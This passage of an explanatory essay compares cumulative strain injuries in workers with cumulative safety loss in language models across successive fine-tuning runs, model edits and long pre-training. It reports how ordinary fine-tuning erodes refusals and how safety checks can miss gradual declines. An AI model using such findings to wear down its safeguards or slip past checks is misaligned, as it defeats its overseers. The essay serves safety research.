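Fear is another reason. *Under-reporting of work-related disorders in the workplace* (1999) describes a survey at three industrial plants. Over 85% of workers had work-related symptoms in a year, and 30% had lost time or gone on restricted duties, but fewer than 5% had officially reported anything. Workers feared reprisals or losing their usual job, thought pain was a normal part of work or ageing, or had seen managers ignore earlier reports. Poultry workers gave similar reasons, and Claims Journal reports that some pork-plant workers also feared retaliation. Others may not know how to report pain.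 In the National Safety Council's survey, about one worker in four didn't know how or wasn't sure whether a procedure existed.

Managers at the three plants were aiming for zero reported injuries, and some misunderstood which injuries they had to record. The companies also ran safety incentives, which typically reward staff for low injury rates. According to the survey, these schemes caused some of the under-reporting, but proving this would require comparing similar plants, or one plant before and after a scheme began. Other evidence is mixed. In a survey of apprentice carpenters listed by Kyung and colleagues, incentives were associated with more reporting, and discipline for injured workers with less.

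Injuries can also go unnoticed because injured workers leave. Gell and colleagues describe a "healthy worker effect", in which people who can't cope with a hard job quit and the others stay. Among the poultry workers in pain, 38% had considered quitting or moving to another line. A plant could therefore have few complaints because its work is safe, because nobody dares to complain, or because the injured workers have left. A low number of user complaints about an AI system is similarly ambiguous.

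### Why passing every task need not clear the shift

An employer can assess the work itself before workers feel pain. For the lower back, NIOSH advises that the risk of injury rises when a lift compresses the spine with more than about 3,400 newtons of force. Hung, Shih and colleagues (2020) point out in *The roles of lumbar load thresholds in cumulative lifting exposure* that this limit applies to a single lift and doesn't account for a career of lifting.

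Scoring methods for the hand do include repetition. An assessor watches the job, or a video of it, and rates how busy the hands are from 0 (idle) through 4 (slow, steady motion) to 10 (rapid motion that the worker struggles to keep up with). They also rate the peak force relative to strength. ACGIH, an American organization of workplace hygienists, publishes limits for the two ratings combined, including an "action limit" at which the employer should start to change the job. At the poultry plant that Ramsey and Musolin surveyed, 81% of the jobs exceeded the action limit.

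Each score describes one job at one time. In the study by Gell and colleagues, 32% of the workers who developed carpal tunnel syndrome had started in jobs above the upper limit, compared with 23% of the other workers. This difference could be due to chance. More than half of the workers changed jobs during the study, so the original score often described work they no longer did.

Assessors can miss an overload even when they score each task accurately, if nobody adds up the scores. Suppose a worker's shoulder should take at most 1 unit of damage a day, and packing, stacking and loading each cause 0.4. Each task passes when compared with the limit separately, but a worker who does all three in one shift reaches 1.2. This is the damage sum applied to a working day. Similarly, small updates to an AI model can each pass a previous-version check while their combined effect is too large.

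The 0.4 figures can be added only if each one is for the time the worker spends on that task. If each is for a full eight-hour shift instead, a worker who divides the shift equally among the three tasks uses only a third of each figure, for a total of 0.4. A task with a full-shift figure of 1.5 fails on its own, but a shift divided equally between it and two tasks with full-shift figures of 0.3 passes, because the total is 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.7. The tasks must also load the same tissue, because a sum of wrist damage and back damage isn't useful.

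### Tools that add the tasks together

Gallagher and other engineers have developed tools that add up the estimated damage from a worker's tasks. LiFFT (2017) covers the lower back, DUET (2018) the forearm and hand, and the Shoulder Tool (2021) the shoulder. For each lifting task, LiFFT estimates damage from little more than the weight of the load, its distance from the lower back and the number of lifts. It then adds the estimates for all the tasks to get a "daily dose". The Cumulative Strain Index also combines the tasks in a shift into one total.

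The estimate depends on how many loads a spine can survive. Nail-Ulloa, Zabala and colleagues (2025), in *A fatigue failure framework for the assessment of highly variable low back loading*, give a relation that Gallagher and colleagues based on tests of cadaver spines:

N = 1,099,098 × e^(−0.122 S)

with S and N as in the foot-tendon equation. At 40% of strength the spine lasts about 8,400 cycles, and at 50% about 2,500. A hundred lifts therefore use up 0.012 of its life at the lower load and 0.041 at the higher one. An assessor who slightly misjudges the load can be wrong about the dose by a factor of three.

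The tools also reduce each lift to its worst posture. Nail-Ulloa and colleagues tried to avoid this at a car plant, where workers rotated through about five stations in an eight-hour shift. They wore motion sensors, and software calculated the changing load on the lower spine, split it into separate cycles and added up the damage. The researchers multiplied the damage per minute by 480 to cover a full shift. Higher totals were associated with more low back pain (odds ratio 2.16).

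That is weak support, because the 108 recordings came from only eight people. The researchers also used the average spinal strength of a 35-year-old man for all eight, although two were women.

The evidence for the three simpler tools is broader. Gallagher and Barbe (2021) say in *The impaired healing hypothesis* that higher damage estimates from each tool were associated with more disorders of the back, arm or shoulder. Gallagher helped develop the tools, so independent tests would be stronger evidence.

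A cross-sectional study misses people who have left, and it can make easy tasks look harmful because workers in pain may have moved to them. If researchers ask about past work, people in pain may remember it as heavier than it was. Finding that risk rises also doesn't show where the limit should be, so a tool could rank jobs correctly and still put the line between safe and unsafe in the wrong place.

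How a tool adds up loads also matters. Hung and colleagues took spinal scans of 553 people in Taiwan, many of them market workers who lifted heavy boxes, and asked about every job they had held. For each person, they multiplied the force on the spine by the time spent under it and added up the results. They then repeated the sum without loads below various thresholds to see which total best predicted a protruding disc. The best total counted only loads of at least 3,000 newtons for men and 2,800 for women, and it predicted better than the total of all loads. Both thresholds were below the official limit for a single lift.

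One of their worked examples suggests why. A man lifts and carries boxes of 10 and 20 kilograms for 20 years. In a plain total, which treats force and time as interchangeable, walking with the boxes accounts for about four-fifths of the sum, although it loads the spine with less than half the force of lifting them.

The thresholds still didn't predict very well. Given one man with a protruding disc and one without, the better total would be higher for the man with the disc about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For women the figure was about 62%. To show that adding tasks together works better than checking them one by one, researchers would need to score the same new workers both ways and see which score better predicted who fell ill.

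A daily dose also resets to zero each morning, even if the tissue has not fully healed. Gallagher and Barbe argue that stress slows healing, and cite an experiment in which small mouth wounds took 40% longer to heal when students were facing exams than during a vacation. If tendons respond the same way, two workers with the same daily dose could start the next shift with different amounts of unhealed damage.

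## Does the harm from successive fine-tuning runs add up?

One fine-tuning run on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. Qi and colleagues (2023) showed this with common training datasets in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, although the loss was smaller than when they trained on examples written to undo the safety training. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) describes experiments on Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo in which refusals dropped sharply within five training steps. It also derives a law in which safety loss grows with the fourth power of training time.

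But a first run doesn't always do damage. In *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a harm score of 1.01 before training on 100 ordinary examples and 1.00 afterwards. The researchers then reworded the questions so that the model was more inclined to refuse them, but kept the original harmless answers. The more inclined the model was to refuse, the higher its harm score after training, up to 2.03. Presumably a model that learns to answer questions it would have refused also becomes more likely to answer harmful ones. Two runs of the same length can therefore do very different amounts of harm, depending on the data.

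### Five domains in a row

In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) measured the effect of such runs in succession. They used LoRA to train two chat models with about 7 billion weights each, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct, on medicine, then law, then code. Each model went through 5,000 examples per domain three times. They repeated the sequence with five random seeds, and later extended it to finance and general science for Llama.

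Their safety score is the average of three percentages: the share of 200 harmful requests that the model refuses, its truthfulness on questions that invite common misconceptions, and 100 minus a measure of social bias. The table gives Llama's score after each domain, with ordinary fine-tuning and with a protective method that Guo and colleagues designed.

| | Original | Medicine | Law | Code | Finance | Science |
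|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| Points lost at this step | | 13.1 | 16.8 | 17.9 | 10.9 | 7.8 |
| Protected fine-tuning | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |
| Points lost at this step | | 1.6 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

In this experiment, the harm from ordinary fine-tuning accumulated. Every domain lowered the score, and even the fifth lowered it by nearly eight points. Mistral's score fell from 88.7 to 39.2 over the first three domains.

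Guo and colleagues describe the decline over the first three domains as accelerating, but the step-by-step scores don't establish that because they come from a single order of domains. Law always came second and code third, so the larger losses at those steps may reflect the domains rather than their position. Guo and colleagues attribute the later slowdown to refusals approaching a floor, but fine-tuning on finance and science may simply do less damage.

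Tests of knowledge would have missed nearly all of this. Over the first three domains, Llama's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic and professional subjects, fell from 46.1 to 44.8, while its average score on medicine, law and code rose from 38.2 to 62.7.

A safety test would have caught the harm after the first fine-tuning run. If a test uses 200 prompts and the model refuses about 90% of them, two tests will rarely differ by more than about six points by chance, and fine-tuning on the first domain alone lowered the safety score by 13 points. So the experiment supports the claim that harm adds up, but not that the harm from each run is too small to notice. Unless the developer has no safety test, the harm resembles a series of accidents more than repetitive strain.

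Guo and colleagues also ran the three original domains in all six possible orders on Llama:

| Order | Final score, ordinary | Final score, protected |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, law, code | 43.6 | 85.2 |
| Medicine, code, law | 44.9 | 84.7 |
| Law, medicine, code | 42.8 | 85.0 |
| Law, code, medicine | 40.5 | 83.9 |
| Code, medicine, law | 43.1 | 84.4 |
| Code, law, medicine | 41.3 | 84.1 |

The order of the fine-tuning runs made a difference of less than five points. Guo and colleagues suggest that sequences ending in code score slightly lower because training on code interferes most with safety. But their lowest scores came from the two orders that end with medicine. Scores also varied by about two points between seeds, so the differences between orders may be due to chance.

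### Is the total the sum of its parts?

Testing whether harm adds up in the strict sense requires knowing what each run does to the original model by itself. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on completing Python code, summarising German text and answering science questions, again in all six orders. Each task comes first in two of the orders, which shows its effect on the original model. They measured harmful compliance, the share of 240 harmful requests that the model carried out, so here a higher number is worse.

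Harmful compliance ended above its starting level in every task order. Mistral's rate rose from 52.1% to an average of 68.7% after the third task, and Llama's rose from 5.8% to an average of 33.5%.

On average, these rises are much smaller than the sum of the separate effects. On the original Llama, code training alone added 24.6 points, German summaries 22.9 and science questions 4.6. If harm added up as in the damage sum for tendons, the three together would have added 52.1 points. The average rise was 27.7, little more than from code alone, and even the worst order added less than the sum, at 46.2. On Mistral, the separate effects add up to 36.6 points, and the average rise was 16.6.

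Later runs sometimes undid part of the harm. All three tasks raised harmful compliance on both models when they came first. Of the 24 runs that came second or third, 14 raised it, eight lowered it and two left it where it was. Much depended on which task came last:

| Task | Mistral, this task alone | Mistral, three tasks ending in this one | Llama, this task alone | Llama, three tasks ending in this one |
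|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 59.2% | 62.5% | 30.4% | 22.1% |
| German summaries | 68.3% | 68.2% | 28.7% | 30.9% |
| Science questions | 65.4% | 75.4% | 10.4% | 47.7% |

Llama was safer after three fine-tuning runs ending in code than after fine-tuning on code alone, which doesn't easily fit a simple picture of wear. By contrast, fine-tuning on science questions did little harm to the original Llama, but after two other tasks it raised harmful compliance to nearly half. The earlier runs seem to have made the model more vulnerable to the science run, much as early heavy loads on bone make later light ones more damaging. A developer who tested the science run only on the original model would have badly underestimated the harm.

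Each three-task figure averages only two orders, and most orders had one seed. Where Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tried three seeds, final scores varied by one to three points, far too little to explain the science result.

They also split 5,000 code examples into three parts and trained on one part after another, changing nothing else. Harmful compliance rose by 22.9 points on Llama and 17.5 on Mistral, compared with 24.6 and 7.1 after one uninterrupted run on 5,000 code examples. On Llama, dividing the training made no clear difference, so the amount of training seems to matter, not the number of updates. Mistral did worse with the divided version, but the ten-point gap is weak evidence because each version was run only once.

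The two studies report different starting points for Mistral. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that the original model complied with 52% of harmful requests. To score 88.7 on Guo and colleagues' scale, it would have to refuse at least 66%, even with perfect truthfulness and no bias. Differences in the model version, the requests and the automated judges could each explain some of the gap. The direction of the change is the same in both studies and is much better established than its size.

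Llama-3-8B also lost some excess caution. The original model refused 72% of a set of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, and after ordinary fine-tuning it refused 12%. Many users would call that an improvement. It doesn't excuse a nearly sixfold rise in compliance with harmful requests, but it means that a falling refusal rate partly reflects a drop in the model's overall caution. A safety score based only on harmful requests will count all of that drop as damage.

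### Keeping updates away from what matters for safety

The protective method in *SafeAnchor* is based on the idea that only a few directions of change in the weights matter much for safety. A direction is a way of changing many weights at once in fixed proportions, such as raising one weight by 0.6 whenever another rises by 0.8. If researchers could find the directions that affect safety, they could let training change the weights in any other direction.

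Guo and colleagues look for these directions with 500 prompts that have good responses, which include both refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones. For each prompt they calculate a gradient, g, a list of how strongly the log-probability of the good response would change if each weight moved a little. They then multiply each gradient by itself to form a grid and average the grids:

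F = (1/500) Σ g gᵀ

F is the Fisher information matrix. If the weights move by a small step δ, the model's probabilities for its responses shift by about ½ δᵀFδ on a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. A small step therefore changes safe behaviour most in the directions where F has a large value.

The formula also shows one way small steps can add up to more than their number suggests. Because the shift grows with the square of the distance from the original weights, twenty equal steps in one sensitive direction produce 400 times the shift of a single step, while twenty steps in unrelated directions produce only about 20 times. The danger of a series of updates therefore depends a good deal on whether they keep pushing the same way. The approximation holds only while the total movement is small, so it can't predict how far a safety score will eventually fall.

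In a typical layer, about eight directions accounted for 90% of the total in F. Because 500 prompts can reveal at most 500 directions, it is fairer to compare eight with 500 than with the 131,072 adjustable numbers in one such LoRA correction. Eight out of 500 is still a strong concentration. With a random sample of training data, the total was spread almost evenly.

During training, the method removes the part of each update that lies along the sensitive directions. Suppose there are two weights, the sensitive direction is (0.6, 0.8), and an update would change the weights by (2, 1). The part along the sensitive direction has length 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, which makes it (1.2, 1.6). The method subtracts this and applies the remaining (0.8, −0.6). It relaxes this restriction in layers that matter less for safety, adds a penalty for changing the model's answers to safety prompts, and recalculates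 the directions after training on each domain.

Most of the benefit comes from the block. After fine-tuning on medicine, law and code, Llama scored 79.6 with a strict block, compared with 43.6 under ordinary fine-tuning. Relaxing the block raised the score to 82.4, and the rest of the method raised it to 85.2. The best of six other protective methods reached 67.4. When Guo and colleagues added text optimised to break down refusals, the protected model still refused 78% of harmful requests, compared with 31% for the unprotected one.

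Even so, the protected model fell from 91.4 to 81.6 over five domains. This gradual decline resembles repetitive strain far more than the unprotected model's collapse does. No domain lowered the score by as much as three points, and a test with 200 prompts could easily miss a drop that small, but the total drop was almost ten points.

The method included a fixed-baseline check for this. After each domain, an automated judge counted refusals on 200 separate harmful requests, and the method retrained the model for 200 steps if the rate had fallen more than 5% below the original. The check triggered three times in the 15 domain steps of the main experiment, and each time the retraining recovered two or three points. Guo and colleagues put the trigger at 86.8, but the average safety score was below that after the third domain and kept falling. One likely reason is that the check counted only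 refusals, while the safety score also includes truthfulness and bias.

Other researchers doubt that safety has weight directions of its own. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) compared the weight changes from safety training with those from harmful fine-tuning. If safety training adds a separate safety component and harmful fine-tuning removes it, the two sets of changes should overlap more than any other pair, but they did not in any layer of any model tested. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) likewise describes safety as "highly entangled with general learning", though it bases this on earlier analyses.

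The two positions are more compatible than they look. A direction can matter for both safety and other tasks, in which case blocking it would protect safety but reduce performance on those tasks. The strict block did lower the average score on the three domains, from 62.7 to 58.3. The gradual decline also makes sense if some of the behaviour depends on directions that the method doesn't protect.

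A simpler measure than the Fisher matrix has been a poor gauge of damage. Researchers can extract a "refusal direction" from a model's internal activity by comparing its responses to harmful and harmless prompts. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tracked how far this direction rotated during fine-tuning. On Mistral, ordinary fine-tuning and a version that mixed in examples of refusal rotated it by almost the same amount, but one model complied with 70% of harmful requests and the other with 1%. Measuring internal change therefore can't replace testing a model's behavior.

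### Thousands of tiny changes

Three or five fine-tuning runs are few compared with the number of movements in a day of food packing. Model editing is a closer match for many light loads. Developers use it to change single facts, such as the name of a country's president, by directly altering some of the model's weights. Researchers have applied thousands of edits in a row to the same model.

ROME, one of the best-known methods, treats a layer of the model as a lookup table. The layer receives a key k, which represents the subject of the fact, and returns a value v, from which later layers produce the answer. To store a new value, ROME changes the layer's weights W to

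W + (v − Wk) kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

where C summarises the keys the layer normally receives. Given the key k, the new weights return exactly v. The term C⁻¹ keeps the change small for keys that come up often. It doesn't make the change zero, so every edit slightly disturbs other facts.

Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, applied such edits one by one to GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two older models with 1.5 and 6 billion weights. With ROME, the models at first slowly forgot earlier edits and got worse at ordinary language tasks. Then, between the 100th and the 1,000th edit, they broke down, forgot nearly everything and could no longer be edited.

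Gupta and colleagues tested whether this breakdown was fatigue failure by making the fatal edit first, on a fresh model, which also broke down. The fatal edits moved the weights about 400 times as far as normal ones did, so the breakdown came from an unusually large edit that happened to fall late in the sequence. A second method, MEMIT, which spreads each edit over several layers, lasted for about 1,400 edits before breaking down. Its fatal edit did no such damage to a fresh model, so MEMIT is the better example of a sudden failure that builds up from many small changes.

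The accidents with ROME turned out to be avoidable. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, found that the published code used two slightly different versions of k in the formula above. When they used one version throughout, GPT-J went through 5,000 edits without a sudden breakdown, though it still declined gradually. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) tested a similar correction on the edits that had broken models, including Llama-2-7B, and at least 91% of those edits then succeeded.

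The gradual decline has a different cause. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) found in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* that repeated edits make the edited weights grow out of proportion to the rest. With MEMIT on Llama-3-8B, the overall size of the weights in some edited layers grew more than tenfold, so their output outweighed that of other layers. Each edit also went further than necessary. Some methods pushed the probability of edited facts to 99%, while the unedited model gave a typical known fact 49%. When the researchers limited the growth and stopped each edit as soon as the new fact became the most likely answer, the model took 10,000 edits without losing performance on six standard tests.

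Later research has mostly confirmed that the decline is avoidable. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, found that repeated edits progressively disrupt the strongest directions in the original weights. Protecting those directions preserved general abilities much better over as many as 20,000 edits. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) reports that models edited with older methods scored near zero on language tasks within about 4,000 edits, while a limit on size kept most scores stable through 20,877, with a noticeable decline in one. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *SCAN*, confined each edit to a small set of components and preserved general knowledge and mathematical ability through 3,000 edits on Gemma 2, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. Fang, Xie and Ran (2026), in *HoReN*, left the weights unchanged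 and stored the edits in a separate memory, which still worked well after 50,000 edits.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the clearest account of why methods differ in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*. They proved limits on how large the edited weights can become after t edits. The limit on growth rises in proportion to t if a method makes each edit without accounting for earlier ones, but with 1 + log t if it tries to preserve them. Going from 100 edits to 10,000 therefore multiplies the limit by 100 in the first case and by less than two in the second. After every edit, their own method calculates the weights as if all the edits so far had been made together on the original model, and its limit doesn't rise with the number of edits.

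They then made 10,000 single edits on models including Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B. Methods that ignored earlier edits broke down after a few hundred. Those that accounted for them lasted for thousands, although one failed at around 6,000, when the model's weights suddenly grew. With the new method, Qwen3's MMLU score was 72.5 after 1,000 edits and 70.5 after 10,000. Small changes therefore need not accumulate if each version is computed from the original model. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such shortcut. The nearest equivalent would be to retrain the original model on all the data collected so far.

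In one case, earlier changes helped. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, studied methods that rescale each edit using running averages from all previous ones. Later edits worked better if the model had been through the earlier edits than if the sequence started halfway. Without the rescaling, performance collapsed. The benefit resembles the way exercise stiffens a tendon, except that the early edits improve the statistics the method uses to plan the next edit, and nothing suggests that they make the model itself more robust.

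### What the editing results leave open

These results are encouraging about knowledge but provide little evidence about safety, because most of the studies track general abilities with tests such as MMLU. MMLU scores barely changed while the safety of Llama-2-7B-Chat collapsed under fine-tuning. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024) is an exception. It tested edited versions of Llama-2-7B for truthfulness and toxic language and found that a few dozen edits worsened the scores with most methods. With many methods the scores improved again at 100 edits, but the researchers attribute this to the damage the edits had done to the model's knowledge, and a damaged model can appear safe because its output is no longer coherent.

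A stable average can also hide changes to particular facts. Liu and colleagues measured how often Qwen3 kept its original answers to questions unrelated to the edits. On one of their two datasets, it kept 11% of its answers after the first 1,000 edits and 9% after 10,000. On the other, the rate stayed near 38%. Most of the changes happened early, while results on the general tests looked good. *UltraEdit* (2025) reports stable performance after up to 2 million edits, but does not test the edited model's broader performance at that scale.

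Nearly all these experiments use models with between 1.5 and 9 billion weights, far smaller than the leading commercial systems. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also tested Gemma-2-9B, the largest of their three models, and its harmful compliance rose only from 2.1% to an average of 8.5%. Gemma differs from the other two in many ways besides size, so this result is no reason to think larger models are safer from this kind of decline. Guo and colleagues cite research in which larger models reverted more readily to their behaviour before safety training. Neither team tested reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and the longest fine-tuning sequence in either study has five runs.

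## Can a model be damaged while its test scores still look sound?

In the fine-tuning experiments so far, a developer who ran a safety test would have found the harm right away. Latent damage, which shows only under further stress, is harder to catch. In the clearest example, longer pre-training raised the test scores of small language models but made the models lose more performance when researchers later fine-tuned them. Some other results look like hidden damage but are losses of an ability that nobody was testing. The evidence for latent damage to safe behaviour is more limited, and part of it is theoretical.

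### How a safety loss could start out invisible

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* argues that fine-tuning on something unrelated to safety, such as school mathematics, can eventually change a model's weights in directions that matter for safety. If there are only a few such directions, fine-tuning should mostly miss them at first, because in a model with billions of weights, a random direction is almost exactly at right angles to any few chosen ones. According to the paper, training can then curve into them.

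Two weights are enough to show how. Suppose that x matters for mathematics and y matters for safety, and that both start at zero. At first training pushes only x, at a speed of about 1, so that x = t after time t. But once x has moved, changing y also helps with the mathematics. Training then pushes y at a speed of c times x, where c is a constant. The speed of y at time t is therefore ct, and like a car accelerating steadily from rest, y covers a distance of

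y = ½ c t²

The original model was at its safest at y = 0. As in the formula with the Fisher matrix, the cost of a small step away grows with the square of the distance:

safety loss = ½ λ y² = ⅛ λ c² t⁴

λ measures how sensitive safety is to changes in y. The loss grows with the fourth power of training time t because it scales with the square of a distance that grows with t². If training pushed y directly from the start, the distance would grow in proportion to t and the loss with t². The table compares the two cases with a steady decline.

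| Share of the run completed | Share of final loss, steady decline | Share of final loss, t² | Share of final loss, t⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 25% | 25% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| 75% | 75% | 56% | 32% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 66% |

On the fourth-power curve, the model shows a ten-thousandth of its final decline a tenth of the way through the run. If its score fell 50 points by the end, it would have fallen 0.005 points by then, which no practical test could detect, and only about three points by halfway. These figures are illustrative, because the law concerns the log-probability of good responses, and a refusal rate may not fall at the same rate.

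A model on this curve would have latent damage in the strict sense. Training the original model for a tenth of the run causes 0.01% of the final loss in safety score. The same amount of training causes 6.7% of that loss in the half-trained model, about 670 times as much, even though the half-trained model starts with a score close to the original's. The difference arises because x has already moved, so each further step changes y more.

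However, the law gives a minimum loss only for the early part of one continuous run on one task. Dividing that run into several updates on the same data would make no difference, because x stays the same between updates. The law doesn't cover a series of unrelated tasks, because the second task might push y back. The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent in infinitely small steps and an original model that is perfect at every safety skill, although an appendix replaces the second assumption with a weaker one.

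The proof also has a gap. It treats the safety loss as a square plus a correction that can be as large as some multiple of t³. When t is small, t³ is larger than t⁴ (ten times larger at t = 0.1), so the correction could cancel the t⁴ term that the law describes. The law follows only if the correction is far smaller than the proof allows, as in the two-weight example, where it is zero. The fourth-power curve is therefore plausible for language models but unproven.

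The paper's experiments test the geometry behind that shape, but not the shape itself, which would require measuring safety at many points during a run. One experiment confirms that a few directions account for most of the sensitivity to changes in safe responses. Another tests an "overlap score", which uses the Fisher information matrix to estimate how far a finished fine-tuning run has moved the weights along those directions. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets and had another model rate the harmfulness of their answers from 1 to 5.

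With full fine-tuning, bad medical advice and risky financial advice produced overlap scores similar to those of openly harmful data, while dialogue summaries and mathematics scored much lower. An important exception was a set of 100 ordinary instructions that earlier researchers had picked out as likely to do harm. It raised Llama's harmfulness from 1.11 to 3.70, but its overlap score did not clearly differ from those of the harmless sets. With LoRA, the score did not clearly track harm at all, which is a serious limitation because LoRA is so widely used.

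The results also don't support the paper's claim that all fine-tuning increases harmfulness, because the effect depends heavily on the model. LoRA training on 100 mathematics problems raised Qwen's harmfulness rating from 1.24 to 3.63, while Llama's barely changed, from 1.11 to 1.10.

### Higher scores, more fragile models

The best evidence of latent damage concerns general ability. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of OLMo-1B, a model with a billion weights. One was pre-trained on 2.3 trillion tokens (word fragments) and the other on 3 trillion. The second version was better before fine-tuning. After both were given the same training in following instructions, it was up to 3% worse at following them and about 2% worse on a set of science questions. It then performed at the level of a version pre-trained on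 half as much text.

This comparison meets the main requirement for showing latent damage, because both versions went through the same stress and the one that scored better before it performed worse afterward. Springer and colleagues call the effect catastrophic overtraining, though the loss is a modest 2% or 3%.

To find the cause, the researchers pre-trained much smaller models on 4 to 128 billion tokens and added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise harmed it, because longer-trained weights were more sensitive to any change. A conflict between old and new material can't explain the result, since random noise contains nothing for a model to learn.

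Springer and colleagues also analyse a simple model that learns strong patterns first and weak ones later. Learning a pattern of strength σ lowers the model's error by σ², but it also gives the noise something more to spoil, which adds kσ to the error, where k depends on the amount of noise. The net change in the noisy model's error is

kσ − σ²

With k = 0.5, a pattern of strength σ = 2 lowers the error under noise by 3. A pattern of strength 0.3 raises it by 0.06, although it would have lowered the error without noise. Once σ drops below k, every new pattern reduces the model's error without noise but increases its error with noise.

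The effect did not appear in OLMo models with 7 billion weights, which had also trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. Larger models may show it only after more pre-training, or may never show it.

The amount of text may also not be the main cause. Developers usually reduce the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, as pre-training goes on. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, measured how much models' predictions changed when they added noise to the weights. In SmolLM3-3B and Apertus-8B, the two models whose developers had kept the learning rate constant for most of pre-training, this sensitivity stayed flat until the developers lowered the rate, after which the sensitivity rose steeply. The amount SmolLM3-3B lost in later fine-tuning jumped at the same point.

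This could partly explain the OLMo result, because the version trained on more text also had a lower learning rate by then. But it can't easily explain the experiments with small models. Springer and colleagues reduced the rate to zero in every case and still found that longer training made the weights more sensitive. The learning rate and the length of training probably both contribute.

Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) tested the effect experimentally in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They pre-trained models with and without learning rate decay, then fine-tuned them all. The table compares, in points, the models trained at a constant rate with the best of those trained with decay.

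| Model size | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8 billion weights | −0.8 | +1.1 |

The differences are small, especially the 0.3, but the ranking reversed at both sizes. A developer who chose between these models by their scores after pre-training would have picked the one that later did worse.

Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models with a billion weights each and compared runs that had learned the new data equally well. The runs with a higher learning rate had lost more general ability, but performance on the new data alone would not have shown this difference.

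All three studies mainly measure general ability and instruction following. They make it plausible that a heavily pre-trained model would also lose its refusals more easily, but they don't test this.

### Losing the ability to learn

Long training can also weaken a network's plasticity, its ability to learn from new data. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained image-recognition networks on thousands of small tasks in a row, each of which involved telling two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses. The tasks did not get harder, so a falling score meant the network was learning less well. The networks got up to 88% right on early tasks, but by the 2,000th they did little better than a simple linear model, and some did worse.

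A second experiment shows how an ordinary score can mask such a loss. Dohare and colleagues taught a network to recognise five kinds of object, then ten, and so on up to 100. Accuracy would fall in any case as the choices multiplied, so they could not have detected damage by comparing the network's scores with its earlier ones, even with a fixed baseline. They therefore trained a new network from scratch at each stage for comparison. The old network did better than the new one at first, but it began to fall behind after 40 kinds of object and was 5% less accurate by the end.

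In a third experiment, a simulated ant-like robot improved at walking for about the first 3 million training steps and then got worse, although its task had not changed. After 20 million steps it failed every attempt, and most of the units in its network had become inactive. Dohare and colleagues largely prevented such failures by resetting a tiny share of the least-used units throughout training, which is more like the continuous repair of living tissue than like rest.

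Language models show a milder version. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, for up to 48 rounds. After every round they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly it learned, and discarded it. Training on the other languages at first helped most of the models learn Vietnamese faster, but all of them eventually learned it more slowly. The smallest model, with 5 million weights, began to slow after the first round, and one with 83 million began to slow after the seventh.

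The researchers fitted the start of the decline with the equation

T = 0.000013 × P^0.83

where P is the number of weights and T the number of 5-billion-token blocks before learning slows. Doubling a model's size delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. For a model with a billion weights, the equation gives about 1.8 trillion tokens, and for one with 7 billion, about 9 trillion. This agrees with the finding that overtraining affected OLMo-1B but not the 7-billion models by 3 trillion tokens. But the largest model in the experiment had only 314 million weights, so the second estimate is an extrapolation to a model 22 times as large.

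Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues treat overtraining as a form of plasticity loss, a reduced ability to learn. Rofin and colleagues describe almost the opposite, a model that changes too easily and so forgets what it knew. OLMo-1B had some of both problems, since the more heavily trained version was worse at the new task as well as at old ones. A model that forgets too easily is fragile in the way a worn tendon is, and its present scores make it look more durable than it is. The comparison with strain fits less well if a model only learns slowly, because it may keep everything it already knows.

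Loss of plasticity is therefore better described as the loss of an untested ability. A developer can measure that ability at any time by training a copy of the model and then discarding the copy, as Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues did. The loss could still become a safety problem if a model that learns poorly also responds poorly to safety retraining, but these experiments did not test that.

### Narrower models with good averages

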